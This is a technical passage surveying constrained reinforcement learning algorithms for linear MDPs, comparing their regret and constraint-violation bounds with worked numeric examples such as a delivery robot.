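With fixed rewards, the proof would work without the mixing step, which Ding and colleagues include to keep the KL divergence bounded. Their update starts from the uniform policy and multiplies by positive numbers, so no probability ever reaches zero, and every mixing term in their final inequality makes the bound larger.

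### What the constants hide

Ding and colleagues call C an absolute constant, but it depends on γ. Inserting α, η and Y_max = 2H/γ into the inequalities above, and ignoring numerical constants and logarithms, gives

Regret(K) ≲ ( dH² + H³ + H³/γ² ) · √K.

The H³/γ² term comes from the squared score (1 + Y_max)² in the mirror-descent error. Dividing by Y_max leaves only one factor of 1/γ in the violation bound. Setting α to about 1/((1 + Y_max)H√K) instead would balance the two terms of the mirror-descent bound and replace H³ + H³/γ² with H³/γ. This requires no extra input, since the user already has to supply γ for the cap.

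The expanded formula also explains why the literature gives two different rates for OPDOP. The theorem's dH^2.5·√T equals dH³√K, whereas a table in Yu and colleagues lists √(d²H⁴K), which is dH²√K. In the 2020 proof, the only term that contains d is dH²√K, and the theorem combines it with H³√K by taking the higher power of each factor. The table covers only problems with many features, where the term with d is the largest. The proof therefore supports the table's smaller rate once d exceeds about H + H/γ².

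Suppose a problem has d = 10 features and H = 10 steps, and the agent may lose an average of 1 unit of reward per episode, a tenth of the maximum. With constants and logarithms set to one, the theorem bounds the average loss by dH³/√K = 10,000/√K. This bound falls to 1 after 10⁸ episodes, as does the bound on the average signed violation. At one second per episode, that takes about three years. Below a million episodes, the bound on the loss is uninformative because it exceeds 10, the maximum possible loss.

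With γ written out, the number of episodes depends heavily on how tight the limit is. The formula gives 9 million episodes if the safest policy beats the threshold by 1, and 10 billion if it does so by only 0.1. The stated theorem therefore overstates the count when the limit is loose and understates it when the limit is tight.

### Changing rewards and an unknown Slater constant

OPDOP assumes that the rewards stay the same throughout and that the user knows γ. PD-POWERS, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, drops both assumptions. It allows adversarial rewards, meaning that an opponent may pick a new reward function before every episode. The agent sees the whole function after the episode, and its regret is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight. The utility function stays fixed, and the main theorem assumes that the agent knows it.

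The strong-duality step of OPDOP fails when rewards change between episodes. Suppose the robot has two streets that save equal amounts of energy, and all 10 parcels are on one street in odd episodes and on the other in even ones. Any fixed policy delivers 5 parcels per episode on average. A robot that happens to choose the right street every time delivers 10, so its regret against the best fixed policy is −5K. The combined inequality then allows Y_max times the violation to be as large as 5K + B. The optimal dual variable cannot rule this out, because it limits the extra reward from breaking the constraint only when the reward function is fixed.

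PD-POWERS bounds the violation through the price itself. Every unit of estimated shortfall raises Y by η, so if Y ends at a moderate value, the total shortfall cannot have been large. OPDOP does not allow this accounting, because a shortfall that occurs while the price is at its cap leaves no trace. PD-POWERS therefore has no cap and uses a regularised dual update instead. With its step sizes α = 1/(H²√K) and η = 1/(H√K), the update is

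Y ← max{ 0, (1 − 1/K)·Y + η( b − V̂_g − H/√K − 2H²/K ) }.

The dual update shrinks the dual variable by a fraction 1/K in each episode and counts slightly less than the full shortfall in utility. Together, these corrections equal the largest change in estimated utility that a single policy update can cause. They depend only on H and K, so the user does not need to know γ.

The Slater policy π̄ is still used, but only in the proof. When Y is high, the combined score consists mostly of utility, and the reweighting pushes the policy towards utility at least as high as that of π̄, which exceeds the threshold by γ, so Y then falls. Yu and colleagues apply this to windows of H√K episodes and show that if Y stays above a level of order H²/γ throughout a window, it must end lower than it began. Hence Y never exceeds Õ(H²/γ), and the total estimated shortfall is at most about Y/η, or H³√K/γ.

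The mixing step is essential because the argument tracks the KL divergence between π̄ and the current policy, which could become very large if the current policy gave almost no probability to an action that π̄ uses. Mixing keeps the probability of every action above 1/(KA), so the divergence is at most log(KA) at each step, or about 20 with four actions and 10⁸ episodes. PD-POWERS can mix in every episode because its analysis, unlike the analysis for linear MDPs, does not need to keep a covering number small.

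### Weighting observations by their variance

PD-POWERS also estimates the transition weights more accurately than ordinary ridge regression, which treats all observations as equally reliable. The value of the next state may be nearly certain after one action and vary widely after another. PD-POWERS estimates this variance with a second regression, on the squared next-state values, and divides each squared error by the estimate. It adds an allowance for estimation error to the variance and keeps the result at or above H²/d, to avoid giving any observation too much weight.

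The gain comes from a fact about whole episodes. The value of the next state lies between 0 and H, so its variance could be of order H² at each step and H³ over an episode. But the total reward of an episode also lies between 0 and H, and its variance is at least the sum of the variances from the individual transitions. That sum is therefore of order H², which saves a factor of √H in the regret. The full bounds are

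Regret(K) = Õ( √(d²H³K) + √(dH⁴K) + H⁵√K/γ² )

Signed violation(K) = Õ( √(d²H³K) + √(dH⁴K) + H³√K/γ ).

The bounds hold for K ≥ d³H³, because the variance estimates need data. The leading term √(d²H³K) equals dH√T, and Wu and colleagues report matching upper and lower bounds of this order for unconstrained linear mixture problems. Yu and colleagues therefore call their regret bound near-optimal when d is large. Removing the cap raises OPDOP's H³/γ² to H⁵/γ², because the mirror-descent error contains the square of the largest dual variable, which is now H²/γ instead of 2H/γ.

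### When the near-optimal rate applies

The term H⁵√K/γ² is smaller than √(d²H³K) only if d is at least H^3.5/γ², which is 3,162/γ² for H = 10. The example with d = 10 fails this condition for every possible γ, because even a margin of 10, the whole range of the utility, would require 32 features. With γ = 1, at least 3,162 features are needed, and the requirement K ≥ d³H³ then becomes 3 × 10¹³ episodes.

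For the example with d = 10 and H = 10, the table shows how many episodes each formula gives for an average regret of 1, again with constants and logarithms set to one.

| Regret bound | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| OPDOP as stated, dH³√K | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| OPDOP with γ written out | 9 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| PD-POWERS, leading term only | 10⁵ | 10⁵ |
| PD-POWERS, all terms | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |

The 10⁵ in the third row is below the theorem's minimum of d³H³ = 10⁶ episodes, so the theorem does not support it. In this example, PD-POWERS has the better stated rate but the weaker guarantee. For fixed rewards and a known γ, OPDOP is the better choice in theory, but only PD-POWERS has a guarantee for rewards that change arbitrarily. These are upper bounds, so they do not show which algorithm learns faster in practice.

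Yu and colleagues tested PD-POWERS in a simulation, on a chain of 12 states with 16 actions, d = 5, H = 10 and rewards that switch every 10 episodes. Over 2,000 episodes and 20 random seeds, it performed best overall on regret and violation against a random policy, a version without the variance weights, and the same team's earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs. The experiment is evidence that the algorithm works, but it doesn't test the theorem, which requires at least 125,000 episodes here. The regret bound would also be too loose to be informative at 2,000 episodes. The best attainable utility in the chain is about 6.8 and the threshold is 6, so γ is at most 0.8 and H⁵√K/γ² is at least about 7 million, while the regret cannot exceed 20,000.

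Neither theorem applies if both the reward and the constraint change over time. Yu and colleagues point to a method by Ding and Lavaei (2023) for such non-stationary problems, but it requires a known bound on the total change in the environment.

Yu and colleagues state three limitations of their algorithm. Its computation may grow with the number of states unless there is a fast way to compute the sums over next states. The terms with γ can dominate when the Slater constant is small, as they do in the example. The violation bound still allows cancellation across episodes, as OPDOP's does.

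## Learning in a linear MDP: keeping the policy class simple

OPDOP and PD-POWERS need no covering argument because they learn a linear mixture model. In a linear MDP, the confidence intervals must hold for every value function the algorithm could produce, so a complicated policy class makes them wider.

OPDOP would make the policy class very large because its policy is a product of factors from all past episodes. Each factor has its own weight vectors and d × d bonus matrix, so the policy in episode 1,000 depends on about a thousand matrices.

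### Why the best action for the current price fails

The simplest way to shrink the policy class is to have the agent plan from scratch in every episode for the reward r + Y·g and take the action with the highest composite score Q_r + Y·Q_g. Its policy would then depend only on the newest estimates and the current dual variable Y.

Without a constraint, Jin and colleagues obtain regret Õ(√(d³H³T)) with a greedy policy. Under this policy, the value of a state is the maximum of Q over the actions. If two Q-functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their maxima also differ by at most ε. A finite set that approximates all the Q-functions therefore also approximates all the value functions.

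With a constraint, the agent needs V_r and V_g separately, because the dual update uses V_g alone. V_r is then the Q_r of whichever action has the highest composite score, rather than a maximum, and it can change abruptly. The delivery robot's two routes tie at Y = 1. At Y = 0.999 the main road scores 0.004 higher and V_r is 10, while at Y = 1.001 the side streets score 0.004 higher and V_r is 6. However finely we approximate Q_r, Q_g and Y, two nearly identical sets of estimates can give values of V_r that differ by 4.

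### Soft-max value iteration

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, solve this by replacing the best action with a soft-max policy:

π(a|s) = exp( α(Q_r(s,a) + Y·Q_g(s,a)) ) / Σ_a′ exp( α(Q_r(s,a′) + Y·Q_g(s,a′)) ).

When α is small, the policy chooses actions almost uniformly, and as α grows it approaches the greedy policy. The rest of the algorithm follows OPDOP, with ridge regression, optimism bonuses, clipped estimates and a dual variable capped at 2H/γ. Unlike in OPDOP, the agent fits Q_r and Q_g directly on the features φ.

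The soft-max is smooth in the composite scores. If no score changes by more than ε, each exponential changes by a factor between e^(−αε) and e^(αε), and so does their sum in the denominator. Each probability therefore changes by a factor between e^(−2αε) and e^(2αε), and the changes in all probabilities add up to at most about 2αε. With α = 10, the robot's V_r falls from 8.4 to 7.6 as Y rises from 0.99 to 1.01, whereas under the greedy policy it would fall from 10 to 6.

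The smoothness reduces reward somewhat, since the agent sometimes takes an action with a lower score. The soft-max policy maximises its expected score plus 1/α times its entropy. Entropy lies between 0 and log A, so the policy's expected score is at most log A/α below that of the greedy choice at each step. Over K episodes of H steps, the total loss is at most KH·log A/α.

This loss calls for a large α, and the covering number calls for a small one. The two demands are far from equal, however. A larger α requires a finer approximation of the scores, but the logarithm of the covering number grows only with log α. Ghosh and colleagues can therefore set

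α = K·log A / ( 2(1 + 2H/γ + H) ),

which limits the total loss to 2H(1 + 2H/γ + H) however many episodes there are, while the confidence intervals widen only by logarithmic factors. The greedy policy is the case α = ∞, where this argument gives no bound at all. Soft-max on the composite score is still in use: *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) applies it where the agent must also learn the features, with the same loss of log A/α per step.

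### What the soft-max bounds guarantee

Under the Slater condition, with high probability, the regret is at most of order √(d³H³T) + (2H/γ)·√(HT), up to logarithmic factors, and the signed violation is Õ(√(d³H³T)). The first term in the regret bound matches the rate of Jin and colleagues for the unconstrained problem. Since T = HK, this term equals √(d³H⁴K).

This bound depends much less on the Slater constant γ than OPDOP's does. In the earlier example with d = 10, H = 10 and an average regret of 1 per episode, with constants and logarithms set to one, the formula gives 11 million episodes for γ = 1 and 27 million for γ = 0.1. OPDOP's bound, with its dependence on γ made explicit, gives 9 million and 10 billion. OPDOP improves its policy in small steps, and its error grows with the square of the largest possible Lagrange multiplier. Soft-max value iteration instead computes a nearly optimal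 policy for the current multiplier in every episode. This comparison is valid only for an environment that fits both linear models.

Keeping the policy near-optimal for the current dual variable Y also has the drawback that the robot keeps jumping from one route to the other. With H = 20, γ = 2, two actions and K = 10,000, the robot's α is about 85 and η is 0.01. If the estimates are exact, it takes the main road with probability 97% at Y = 0.99 and 3% at Y = 1.01, and a single episode on the main road raises Y by almost 0.02. Longer runs make the switching sharper, because α grows with K and the steps in Y shrink only like 1/√K. This behavior is consistent with the theorem because the theorem bounds signed violation.

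In a simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, a scheduler starts each episode with nine jobs, has ten steps to send them two at a time to an unreliable machine, and must finish about eight on average. Over 200,000 episodes, with results averaged over ten runs, regret grew roughly like √K, and cumulative violation oscillated but approached zero. The environment has ten states and two actions, which gives d = 20. For these values √(d³H⁴K) is about 4 million, twice the largest possible regret, so the simulation shows that the method can work but cannot confirm the bound.

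### Zero violation for a long enough run

The algorithm can also bring the signed violation down to zero if the agent aims for a stricter threshold b + Δ, as in the finite-state case. A Δ of order √(d³H⁴/K) is enough. The stricter problem must still have a solution, so Δ must be smaller than γ, which requires K to exceed about d³H⁴/γ².

The stricter threshold lowers the reward by at most HΔ/γ per episode, which adds about (H/γ)·√(d³H⁴K) to the regret over K episodes. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly report regret with the same growth in T and an extra factor of H. In the example with d = H = 10 and γ = 1, reaching an average regret of 1 takes about 1.2 billion episodes instead of 11 million.

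The zero still refers to the signed sum, not to each episode.

### Changing rewards and the price of mixing

Soft-max value iteration relies on rewards and utilities staying fixed. If they change, planning for the current estimate can fail badly. In the earlier example, where the parcels alternate between two streets, an agent that plans for the most recent rewards goes to the wrong street every time. To compete with the best fixed policy, the agent has to change its behaviour slowly by basing each policy on the accumulated scores of many episodes, which brings back the problem of the many matrices.

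The team behind PD-POWERS addressed it in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, with a technique that Cassel and Rosenberg (2024) had developed for unconstrained problems. The agent divides the run into epochs and starts a new one whenever the determinant of the data matrix Λ has doubled for some step h. Within an epoch all bonuses use the same matrix. That leaves the clipping, because a sum of clipped functions has no short description. Instead of clipping, the agent multiplies every feature vector by

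σ( log K − β_φ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This factor is almost 1 in directions with plenty of data and almost 0 where data are scarce. The agent works with lost reward, 1 − r, and cost, 1 − g, so an estimate near zero is optimistic. All estimates in an epoch now have the same form (one weight vector and one multiple of a common bonus, times a common factor). Their sum over any number of episodes also has this form.

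Mixing breaks this structure. The agent needs it for the same reason as PD-POWERS, to bound the dual variable. But each mixing step adds a separate exponential to the policy, which is why the logarithm of the covering number grows with the square of the number of mixing steps. The algorithm therefore mixes only once every K^m episodes, for some m between 0 and 1, and the choice of m trades two costs against each other:

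- There are K^(1−m) mixing steps. The bonuses grow in proportion to this number, and their total over the run grows like K^(1−m)·√K = K^(3/2−m).
- Between mixing steps the price can drift, so the agent has to use a price step η of order K^(−m) to keep Y moderate. As for PD-POWERS, a bounded Y then allows a total shortfall of order 1/η = K^m.

The two are equal at m = 3/4, which gives a rate of Õ(K^(3/4)) for both regret and signed violation. The full violation bound has the leading term (dH⁵/γ)·K^(3/4). This result was the first sublinear guarantee for linear CMDPs with adversarial rewards. In this setting, the agent sees each episode's full reward function but observes the utility, which comes from a fixed distribution, only for the actions it takes.

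### An algorithm without mixing

Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, remove the mixing step and reach a √K rate without a Slater condition, even when rewards and utilities change arbitrarily between episodes. They keep the epochs and the contracted features, with a contraction factor that falls to 1/2 where the bonus reaches 1/4 and keeps every estimate below 2H in absolute value. They introduce a new way for the agent to choose its policy and the weight it puts on the constraint.

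**The policy.** Adaptive follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) recomputes the policy from all scores since the epoch began:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ exp( −(1/cₖ)·Σ_τ [ Q_loss^τ(s,a) + Y_τ·Q_cost^τ(s,a) ] ), with cₖ = (H/2)·√( Σ_τ (1 + Y_τ)² ).

Because cₖ grows with the dual variables, the policy does not jump when they stay large for a while. Mirror descent, which OPDOP and PD-POWERS use, updates the previous policy. If its step size shrinks over time, its regret bound contains the largest KL divergence between two policies, which is infinite. FTRL starts from the uniform policy at every update, and the KL divergence from any policy to the uniform policy is at most log A, so mixing is unnecessary.

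**The price.** The agent keeps a running total Z of the estimated shortfall. Let Ŝₖ be the estimated cost of episode k minus the cost limit H − b. After the episode the agent sets

Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ + Ŝₖ − Rₖ, Yₖ₊₁ = min{ Φ′(Zₖ₊₁), K⁸ }, where Φ(z) = e^(κz) − 1.

The price is thus κ·e^(κZ), which grows exponentially with the accumulated shortfall. Φ is a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the system is from where it should be. The constant κ is at most 1/(36H√K), and Rₖ is a small allowance that the agent subtracts each time:

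Rₖ = 108κH² + 2G·Yₖ / √( Σ_{τ≤k} Y_τ² ), with G = H²(log A + 20)·√( dH·log(2K) ).

This form of the multiplier update comes from *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026), which proves expected regret of order √T and violation of order √T·log T over T rounds of a simpler problem without states.

### The key inequality

The proof has to show that regret and the final value of Φ cannot both be large. It combines two bounds.

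The first concerns the policy. In a single state, if the scores of episode τ are at most L_τ in size, FTRL loses at most (log A/4 + 4√2)·√(Σ_τ L_τ²) against any fixed choice of action. Here L_τ = 2H(1 + Y_τ). Summing over the H steps and over the epochs, of which there are at most 1.5·dH·log(2K), gives a loss of G·√(K + Σₖ Yₖ²). The best policy π* has no true shortfall in any episode, and optimism ensures that errors on its path do not add to the bound. Including the errors on the agent's own path gives

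Regret(K) + Σₖ YₖŜₖ ≤ E + G·√( Σₖ Yₖ² ), with E = Õ( √(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴ ).

The second bound concerns the price. Since e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² for z ≤ 1, a single update satisfies

Φ(Zₖ₊₁) − Φ(Zₖ) ≤ Yₖ·( Ŝₖ − Rₖ + κ(Ŝₖ − Rₖ)² ) ≤ Yₖ·( Ŝₖ − Rₖ/2 ).

The second step holds because the allowance Rₖ is large enough to cover twice the squared term. Summing over all episodes, with Φ(Z₁) = 0, gives

Φ(Z_{K+1}) ≤ Σₖ YₖŜₖ − ½·Σₖ YₖRₖ.

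It remains to compare the allowances with the term G·√(ΣYₖ²). Write Wₖ for the sum of Y_τ² up to episode k. Then ½YₖRₖ is at least G·(Wₖ − Wₖ₋₁)/√Wₖ, which is at least G·(√Wₖ − √Wₖ₋₁). These differences add up to G·√W_K, exactly the term in the first bound. Adding the two bounds therefore cancels everything that depends on the prices:

Regret(K) + Φ(Z_{K+1}) ≤ E.

The regret bound is immediate, because Φ is never below −1 and so Regret(K) ≤ E + 1.

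For the violation, the regret may be negative, but it cannot be below −HK. Hence Φ(Z_{K+1}) ≤ HK + E, and inverting the exponential gives

Z_{K+1} ≤ (1/κ)·log( 1 + HK + E ).

This is where the exponential matters. If Φ were Z²/√K, the same step would only show that Z is at most of order K^(3/4). The exponential reduces the HK to a logarithm, and 1/κ is of order √K. The total true shortfall equals Z_{K+1}, plus the sum of the allowances Rₖ, plus the amount by which the estimates were too optimistic. All three are within Õ(E), so with probability at least 1 − δ

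Regret(K), Signed violation(K) = Õ( √(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴ ).

This argument does not use the Slater policy that PD-POWERS relies on to keep the dual variable small. The dual variable may grow here because the allowance grows with it and covers the extra regret.

The proof must also show that capping the dual variable at K⁸ does no harm. Without the cap, the only bound available in advance is exponential in K, and it would enter the covering number. Suppose the cap first takes effect in some episode. Until then the key inequality holds as derived, and it implies that the dual variable is at most of order K^(7/2), times factors in d, H and log A. This is below K⁸ once K exceeds a multiple of dH(log A + 20), so the cap never takes effect for such K. For smaller K the theorem holds trivially. The cap may not be needed, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of (1 + Y_τ), divided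 by cₖ, is at most 2√K/H, so the policy's parameters stay bounded however large the dual variables are.

### From signed to hard violation

Two changes extend the guarantee to hard violation. First, the agent adds max{0, Ŝₖ} instead of Ŝₖ to the running total, so a safe episode no longer reduces Z. Second, it replaces Yₖ in the policy's scores with Ȳₖ, which equals Yₖ if the estimated shortfall is positive and zero otherwise.

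The second change repairs the first bound in the proof, which needs a quantity that is linear in the estimated cost. The positive part is not linear, but Yₖ·max{0, Ŝₖ} = Ȳₖ·Ŝₖ, and the right-hand side is linear. The authors disclose that a generative AI tool suggested this step. The rest of the derivation then works as before. The proof also requires that, with high probability, the estimated shortfall never exceeds the true one in any episode, so estimation errors cannot cancel either. Regret and hard violation then satisfy the same bound as above, though the regret is still a signed sum.

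### How much the better rate is worth

At K = 10⁸, K^(3/4) is 10⁶ and √K is 10⁴, a hundredfold difference before other factors are included. The table includes those factors for d = H = 10 and γ = 1, with constants and logarithms set to one. Each episode can lose at most 10 units of reward and miss the threshold by at most 10.

| Algorithm | What may change between episodes | Slater condition | Regret per episode | Violation per episode |
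|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-max value iteration | Nothing | Needed | 0.34 | 0.32 (signed) |
| Periodic mixing | Rewards | Needed | 1,100 | 11,000 (signed) |
| Adaptive FTRL, no mixing | Rewards and utilities | Not needed | 0.52 | 0.52 (signed or hard) |

The bounds for periodic mixing are uninformative at this length. Its regret bound becomes informative at about 10¹³ episodes and its violation bound at about 10²⁰, while adaptive FTRL needs about 1.5 million episodes.

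The constants in the new theorem are large, however. With four actions and K = 10⁸, 1/κ is 3.6 million. The weight on the constraint starts near zero and reaches 1 only when Z is about 54 million, which corresponds to an average shortfall of more than 0.5 per episode over the whole run. With the explicit constants from the proof, the sum of the allowances Rₖ, which is only one part of the violation bound, exceeds the largest possible violation until K is close to 10¹².

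Yu, Wei and Lee did not use these constants in their experiment. They used the chain environment from the PD-POWERS experiment, now with d = 22, and set the bonus width to 0.01, although the theorem requires more than 150,000. Over 5,000 episodes and five seeds, their signed-violation algorithm had lower regret and violation than periodic mixing in the later episodes, and both quantities grew almost linearly for periodic mixing. The result favours the new algorithm's design, but the guarantee does not apply to the version they ran.

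### What the guarantees require

For adversarial rewards and utilities, the theorem needs full-information feedback. After every episode the agent must learn the reward and utility of all actions in all states, including those it never tried. This is realistic if both functions are formulas that depend on published data, such as the day's orders and energy prices, but not if a harm can be observed only when the agent causes it. Yu, Wei and Lee note that a modified algorithm can learn the utility from visited states alone if the utility comes from a fixed distribution. Soft-max value iteration needs reward and utility observations only where the agent goes, but both functions must stay fixed.

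When utilities vary, the benchmark π* also changes, to the best policy that meets the threshold in every episode. If only the side streets save enough energy on a few icy days, the robot's π* takes the side streets all year, and low regret means delivering about 6 parcels, not 8. A more ambitious benchmark would have to meet the threshold only on average, but Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu showed in 2009 that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear against this benchmark.

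All three algorithms assume that the transition probabilities are fixed and exactly linear in known features. Their theorems contain no term for approximation error, unlike the unconstrained result of Jin and colleagues. They also assume a finite set of actions, since the agent computes a score for each one. The number of actions has little effect on the bounds, since going from four actions to a million raises the factor log A + 20 only from 21 to 34. A robot that chooses a steering angle from a continuous range would first need a grid of angles, and the regret bounds would then hold only relative to policies on that grid.

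## Meeting the constraint in every episode

Soft-max value iteration adjusts the dual variable Y after each episode, so later safe episodes have to make up for earlier violations. Under hard violation, later episodes cannot offset earlier ones, so the agent has to find a policy that meets the threshold before it acts. The linear programs of Efroni and colleagues find such a policy only when the states can be listed. Some algorithms for linear MDPs allow total violation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. OPSE-LCMDP allows no violation but requires a safe policy at the start.

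### Searching for the price before acting

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, keep the soft-max policy of their earlier algorithm but choose the dual variable Y differently. At the start of each episode, the agent sets Y = 0, computes the soft-max policy and estimates its utility V̂_g. If the estimate is below b, the agent raises Y by a small step and computes the policy again. It runs the policy only once V̂_g reaches b or Y reaches √K.

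For the delivery robot with K = 10,000 and H = 20, the prescribed soft-max parameter α = √K·log A/(4H) is about 0.87. If the estimates are exact, the robot takes the main road with probability 97% at Y = 0 and would save only 6.1 units of energy. The probability falls smoothly as Y rises and reaches 1/2 at Y = 1, where the robot saves exactly 8 units and the search stops. The robot then takes the main road with probability 1/2 in every episode, which is the best policy. A greedy policy cannot achieve this at any value of Y.

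The proof starts from optimism and the small loss of the soft-max policy. In every episode, with high probability,

V_r(π*) − V̂_r + Y·( V_g(π*) − V̂_g ) ≤ H·log A/α = 4H²/√K.

Since V_g(π*) is at least b, the reward gap V_r(π*) − V̂_r is at most 4H²/√K + Y·(V̂_g − b). The last term is zero if the search stops at Y = 0, and negative if it ends at Y = √K with V̂_g still below b. Otherwise, the steps in Y are so fine that V̂_g exceeds b by at most about 1/K, and since Y is at most √K, the term is at most about 1/√K. Over K episodes, these gaps add up to order H²√K. The rest of the regret comes from the agent overestimating the reward of its own policies, which the elliptical potential lemma bounds by Õ(√(d³H⁴K)).

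For the violation, only the episodes that end at the cap can have an estimate below b. Setting Y = √K in the inequality, and using the fact that V̂_r is at most H, gives

b − V̂_g ≤ H/√K + 4H²/K,

so these shortfalls add up to about H√K. Errors in V̂_g contribute another Õ(√(d³H⁴K)), and this is the final bound on both regret and hard violation. The argument never uses the optimal price, which may be enormous when no policy has room to spare, and so it needs no Slater condition.

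Without such a margin, hard violation of order √K is unavoidable. If the utility equals the reward and the threshold equals the best attainable value, every unit of lost reward is also a unit of violation. The lower bound for unconstrained regret, of order d√(H³K), therefore applies to the violation too. For d = H = 10, this lower bound is a tenth of the upper bound.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the search on their job-scheduling simulation for 300,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs. It accumulated much less hard violation than their earlier algorithm and a finite-state primal-dual method, and after about 150,000 episodes it chose policies that met the limit. The other two methods earned slightly more reward because they kept violating it. The experiment changed the dual variable in steps of 1/(H√K), but the proof requires steps so small that the running time grows exponentially with H,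 so the version they ran has no guarantee.

### Small overshoot with less computation

*Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (Peng, Zu and colleagues, 2026) presents APMPO, a computationally efficient algorithm that does not need a full model of the environment. Under the Slater condition, APMPO bounds both hard violation and the positive part of the regret by Õ(√K). Without that condition, both bounds become Õ(K^(3/4)), the first sublinear guarantee of this kind.

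Under the Slater condition, a bound on the positive part of the regret follows from bounds on ordinary regret and hard violation, because a policy that misses the threshold by Δ earns at most Y*Δ more than π*. Therefore

positive-part regret ≤ Regret(K) + Y* · Hard violation(K),

and Y* is at most H/γ. Any algorithm that bounds ordinary regret and hard violation by √K therefore also bounds the positive part by √K, with a constant up to 1 + H/γ times larger. Without a margin Y* can be arbitrarily large, and there APMPO's separate guarantee for the positive part is a real gain.

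For hard violation alone, the October 2026 algorithm of Yu, Wei and Lee has since reached √K efficiently without a Slater condition.

### When to fall back on a safe policy

To avoid violations altogether, the agent has to judge policies by a pessimistic estimate of their utility, which subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. If this estimate is at least b, then with high probability the true utility is too. But early in learning the bonuses are so large that no policy's estimate reaches b. The agent then needs a policy π̄ that it already knows to be safe, with V_g(π̄) ≥ b + γ, where γ is the safety margin. The previous sections only assumed that π̄ exists, but here the user has to supply it.

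*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first solves the problem for a linear bandit, a decision problem with a single step. Each action is a vector of length at most 1, and its expected reward and utility are linear in that vector. The confidence width of a policy π's utility, w(π), is the average of C_u‖a‖_{Λ⁻¹} over the policy's actions a, where C_u is of order √d. The estimated utility can be off by w(π), and the pessimistic estimate is lower by another w(π), so it can lie up to 2w(π) below the true utility.

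The agent runs π̄ in every round where w(π̄) > γ/2. In all other rounds it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic utility is at least b. Once w(π̄) ≤ γ/2, the pessimistic utility of π̄ is at least b + γ − γ = b, so at least one policy qualifies. In the robot example, γ is 2, so the robot drives the side streets until their width falls to 1.

The agent rarely has to fall back on π̄, because every time it does so it learns about π̄. Each such round adds more than γ²/(4C_u²) to the sum of squared uncertainties, and the elliptical potential lemma limits that sum to about 2d·log K. The number of rounds with π̄ is therefore at most of order

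d·C_u²·log K / γ².

In the simplest case, π̄ always plays the same action of length 1. After n plays, the action's width is C_u/√(1 + n), so it takes about 4C_u²/γ² plays to bring the width down to γ/2. With d = 10, γ = 1, unit noise and a failure probability of 5%, that is about 840 rounds out of a million, or 1,040 out of 100 million.

### Why mixing restores optimism

The usual regret proof needs the chosen policy to look at least as good as π*. But π* may meet the threshold exactly, in which case its pessimistic utility falls below b and the agent may not choose it. Kitamura and colleagues compare the chosen policy with a mixture instead, which runs π* with probability α and π̄ otherwise. The pessimistic utility of the mixture is at least

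b + (1 − α)·( γ − 2w(π̄) ) − α·2w(π*).

The largest α that keeps this at b or above is (γ − 2w(π̄)) / (γ − 2w(π̄) + 2w(π*)). With this α, the width of the mixture, (1 − α)w(π̄) + αw(π*), equals (1 − α)γ/2, so the probability of running π̄ is 2/γ times that width. If π* earns at most B more than π̄, the mixture loses at most 2B/γ times its own width in reward. An extra reward bonus of that size covers the loss, so the mixture looks at least as good as π*. Since the mixture passes the safety test, the policy the agent chooses looks at least as good as the mixture.

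Suppose both of the robot's routes have a width of 0.5. Then α = 1/2, and the mixture takes the main road a quarter of the time. It saves 9 units, its pessimistic utility can be as low as 8, and it delivers 7 parcels, one fewer than π*. The gap between π* and π̄ is B = 2, so the extra bonus is (2 × 2/2) × 0.5 = 1, which makes up for the missing parcel.

The agent never computes the mixture, which is used only in the proof. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had used the same technique in finite-state problems to bound the reward lost by setting a stricter threshold.

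### From one step to many

In a linear MDP, the agent uses ridge regression to estimate an optimistic reward, a pessimistic utility and a compensation, which is the expected total of the extra bonuses that a policy will collect. Ideally, the agent would maximise the optimistic reward plus the compensation over all policies whose pessimistic utility is at least b. A linear program for this would again need variables for every state.

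The Lagrangian method also fails, because it relies on strong duality. Strong duality depends on the value being a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. The agent clips its estimates to the range of possible values to stop errors from growing from step to step, and the clipped estimates no longer have this form.

Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP (optimistic-pessimistic softmax exploration), searches only among composite soft-max policies:

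π_Y(a|s) ∝ exp( ( Q_comp(s,a) + Q_r(s,a) + Y·Q_g(s,a) ) / κ ).

Here Q_comp is the compensation, Q_g is the pessimistic utility, κ is a small constant, and Y is the multiplier (λ in their paper). Raising Y shifts the agent from exploration towards safety. In each episode, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It tests the policy for the highest allowed price, Y_max = Õ(dH⁴/γ²). If its pessimistic utility is below b, the agent runs π̄.
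2. Otherwise it tests Y = 0. If that policy passes, the agent runs it.
3. Otherwise it has one price that fails and one that passes. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval whose lower end fails and whose upper end passes, and repeats. At the end it runs the policy for the upper price.

The agent runs only π̄ or policies that have passed the test, so with high probability it never violates the constraint. The largest Y must be big enough to outweigh both the reward and the compensation. With exact estimates, the utility of the soft-max policy never falls as Y rises. Estimated utility can fall, but Kitamura and colleagues bound it between true values and show that the largest Y passes the test whenever the agent has enough data about π̄. As in the bandit, the elliptical potential lemma limits the number of episodes without enough data, here to order d³H⁴/γ², up to logarithmic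 factors.

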